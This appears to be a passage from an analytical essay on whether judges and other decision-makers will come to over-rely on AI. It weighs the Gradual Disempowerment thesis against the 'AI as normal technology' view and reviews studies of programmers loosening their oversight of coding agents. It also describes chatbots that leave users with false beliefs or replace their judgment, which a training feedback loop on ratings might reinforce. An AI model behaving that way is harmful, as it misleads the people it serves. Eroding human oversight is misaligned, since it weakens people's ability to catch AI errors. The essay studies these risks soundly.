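They regard that last outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Their paper focuses on the economy, culture and states, but they say similar arguments could apply to law. For example, a government that wants to imprison its critics currently needs many police officers, prosecutors and judges to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If software did most of their work, fewer people could refuse.

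The argument depends heavily on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that give it up. This is plausible for some businesses, but courts usually have a monopoly, and a defendant can't take his case to a faster one. Court leaders may still compete over official scores or how many cases they handle. The pressure should be stronger on arbitration providers, who need customers, and strongest on armies at war.

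*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The narrower argument about courts doesn't need that assumption, because the president in the example became more confident in software that never changed.

### The case that institutions will adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower and more manageable change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the use of AI in important decisions will spread over decades, as electricity did in factories, because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes can do serious harm.

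Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, including criminal risk prediction. Most of these rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The bail tool in Wisconsin and Utah fits this description, since it adds up points for nine facts about a defendant.

Language models have entered courts much faster, as in Shenzhen. But using a tool is different from depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Most of the surveyed American federal judges who had tried an AI tool did not use one every week.

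Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulation can stop competitors from cutting back on safety. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They argue that companies race to cut safety when they can make other people pay for accidents, and that the race ends once the law makes the companies pay.

Courts don't meet that condition very well. If a judge signs a bad draft, the defendant goes to prison and the court gets credit for closing a case. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and no regulator can revoke a court's licence. Courts may therefore adapt more slowly than car companies, unless appeals or audits make their errors visible. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their reply doesn't cover systems like Lavender.

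They also accept part of the argument they oppose. They write that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the arrangement usually either "devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp" or loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops, so their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is mostly about whether institutions will build such controls in time.

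### What happens as programmers gain experience

The most detailed data on how reliance changes come from programmers who use AI agents. Anthropic sells an agent called Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user steps in.

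Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That is a reasonable reading, but not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

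New and experienced users could also be different kinds of people. Someone who distrusts the agent may give up after ten sessions, so the users who reach 750 probably trusted it more from the beginning. Automatic approval could then be more common among experienced users even if nobody's attitude changed. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow a fixed group of users and account for those who left.

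Anthropic staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Anthropic used Claude to judge whether the tasks had succeeded. If that measurement is right, at least some of the decline in interventions was a sensible response to a better tool.

The company has a commercial interest in these results. It uses them to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action, which would make its product slower to use. It does publish many of the study's limitations, and Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view of such rules from a different argument. Still, an independent study would be more convincing, especially one that measured how many of the agent's mistakes users caught.

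A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert, so the people who knew most about a task delegated more of the work. Experts' sessions were also more successful, which suggests that heavy delegation can reflect skill as well as carelessness.

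### The same reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

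About 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely and the rest didn't change. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions spent longer in a queue, not because reviewers read more slowly.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains the pattern best. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. But comments mostly record the problems a reviewer finds. If the agents' code got better, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less.

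Yu and colleagues also checked how reviewers treated code by people in the same projects. Approval of human code fell over the period while approval of AI code rose, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient overall. But habituation and better AI code would each raise approval of AI code alone, so this comparison can't separate them. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality directly and can't rule out real improvement. To settle this, researchers could give experts an undated mix of early and late AI submissions and ask which ones deserved approval.

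Even careful reviewers may check only part of what an agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Programmers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The survey ran only once, so it can't show whether these habits developed over time. But it suggests that a judge who carefully reads an AI draft might still approve the agent's search for precedents without checking what it left out.

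### Asking a chatbot what to do

Anthropic has also studied people who hand over personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked what to write to a partner, sent the chatbot's text unchanged and later regretted it.

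Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which involved false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using a different set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate. Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the models caused the increase. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more. The trend is therefore much weaker evidence than the December figures, which come from a random sample.

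Users gave these conversations a higher share of positive ratings than average. This could create a different feedback loop, because AI companies use ratings to train their models. If people like chatbots that tell them what to do, training may produce more of them, even if people check facts as carefully as before.

Two of the study's four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they have a stake in the wider theory. The study's subject matter also differs from court cases. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is deciding about her own life. A judge who asks a chatbot who should win a case won't suffer from bad advice in the same way, because she is deciding for other people, so she may be less likely to discover that the advice was bad.

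### Does saying "I trust it" mean anything?

Surveys about AI can measure use, trust or checking, which can change independently. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of programmers used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Even if the two samples are comparable, the increase shows only that more programmers used agents, possibly because employers required them.

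Questions about trust have a different weakness, which is that the answers may not match how much people rely on a system. The students in Skitka's flight experiment underestimated how accurate their automated aid was, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Public trust in AI could therefore fall every year even as people checked it less. A rise in trust would be equally hard to interpret if the systems had improved. Repeated surveys can show whether people will accept AI in courts, but to measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do when the AI is wrong.

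### From programmers to judges

The studies of programmers provide reasonable evidence that people approve more of an AI system's work as they gain experience, but much less evidence that the final results get worse. Both findings are hard to apply to judges because software is unusually easy to check. A programmer can run the code, and a bad mistake often produces an error message within minutes.

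Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, where checking an answer can take a lot of work. That may be true at first, but the work also gives judges a reason to skip the check, and they may never learn that they should have checked. If a judge signs an AI draft that misquotes a witness and nobody appeals, nothing happens to reduce her confidence. Judges could therefore rely on AI less than programmers do at first, but their reliance could be harder to correct once it has grown.

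The few long-term records from courts don't show steady growth in reliance. Virginia's sentencing tool lost influence over the years, and Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT less over time, though some may have moved to other chatbots. In both places, judges could ignore the tool and decide cases as they had before.

A judge in Shenzhen has less freedom to do that. With her caseload, she would struggle to write every judgment herself, even if she stopped trusting the drafts. Reliance is probably most likely to last and grow where a court has set its caseload assuming that judges will use the software. Shenzhen's court could test this by following the same judges for several years. It would need to record how much of each draft they changed and have outside judges reread a random sample of cases to see whether the drafts had needed changing.
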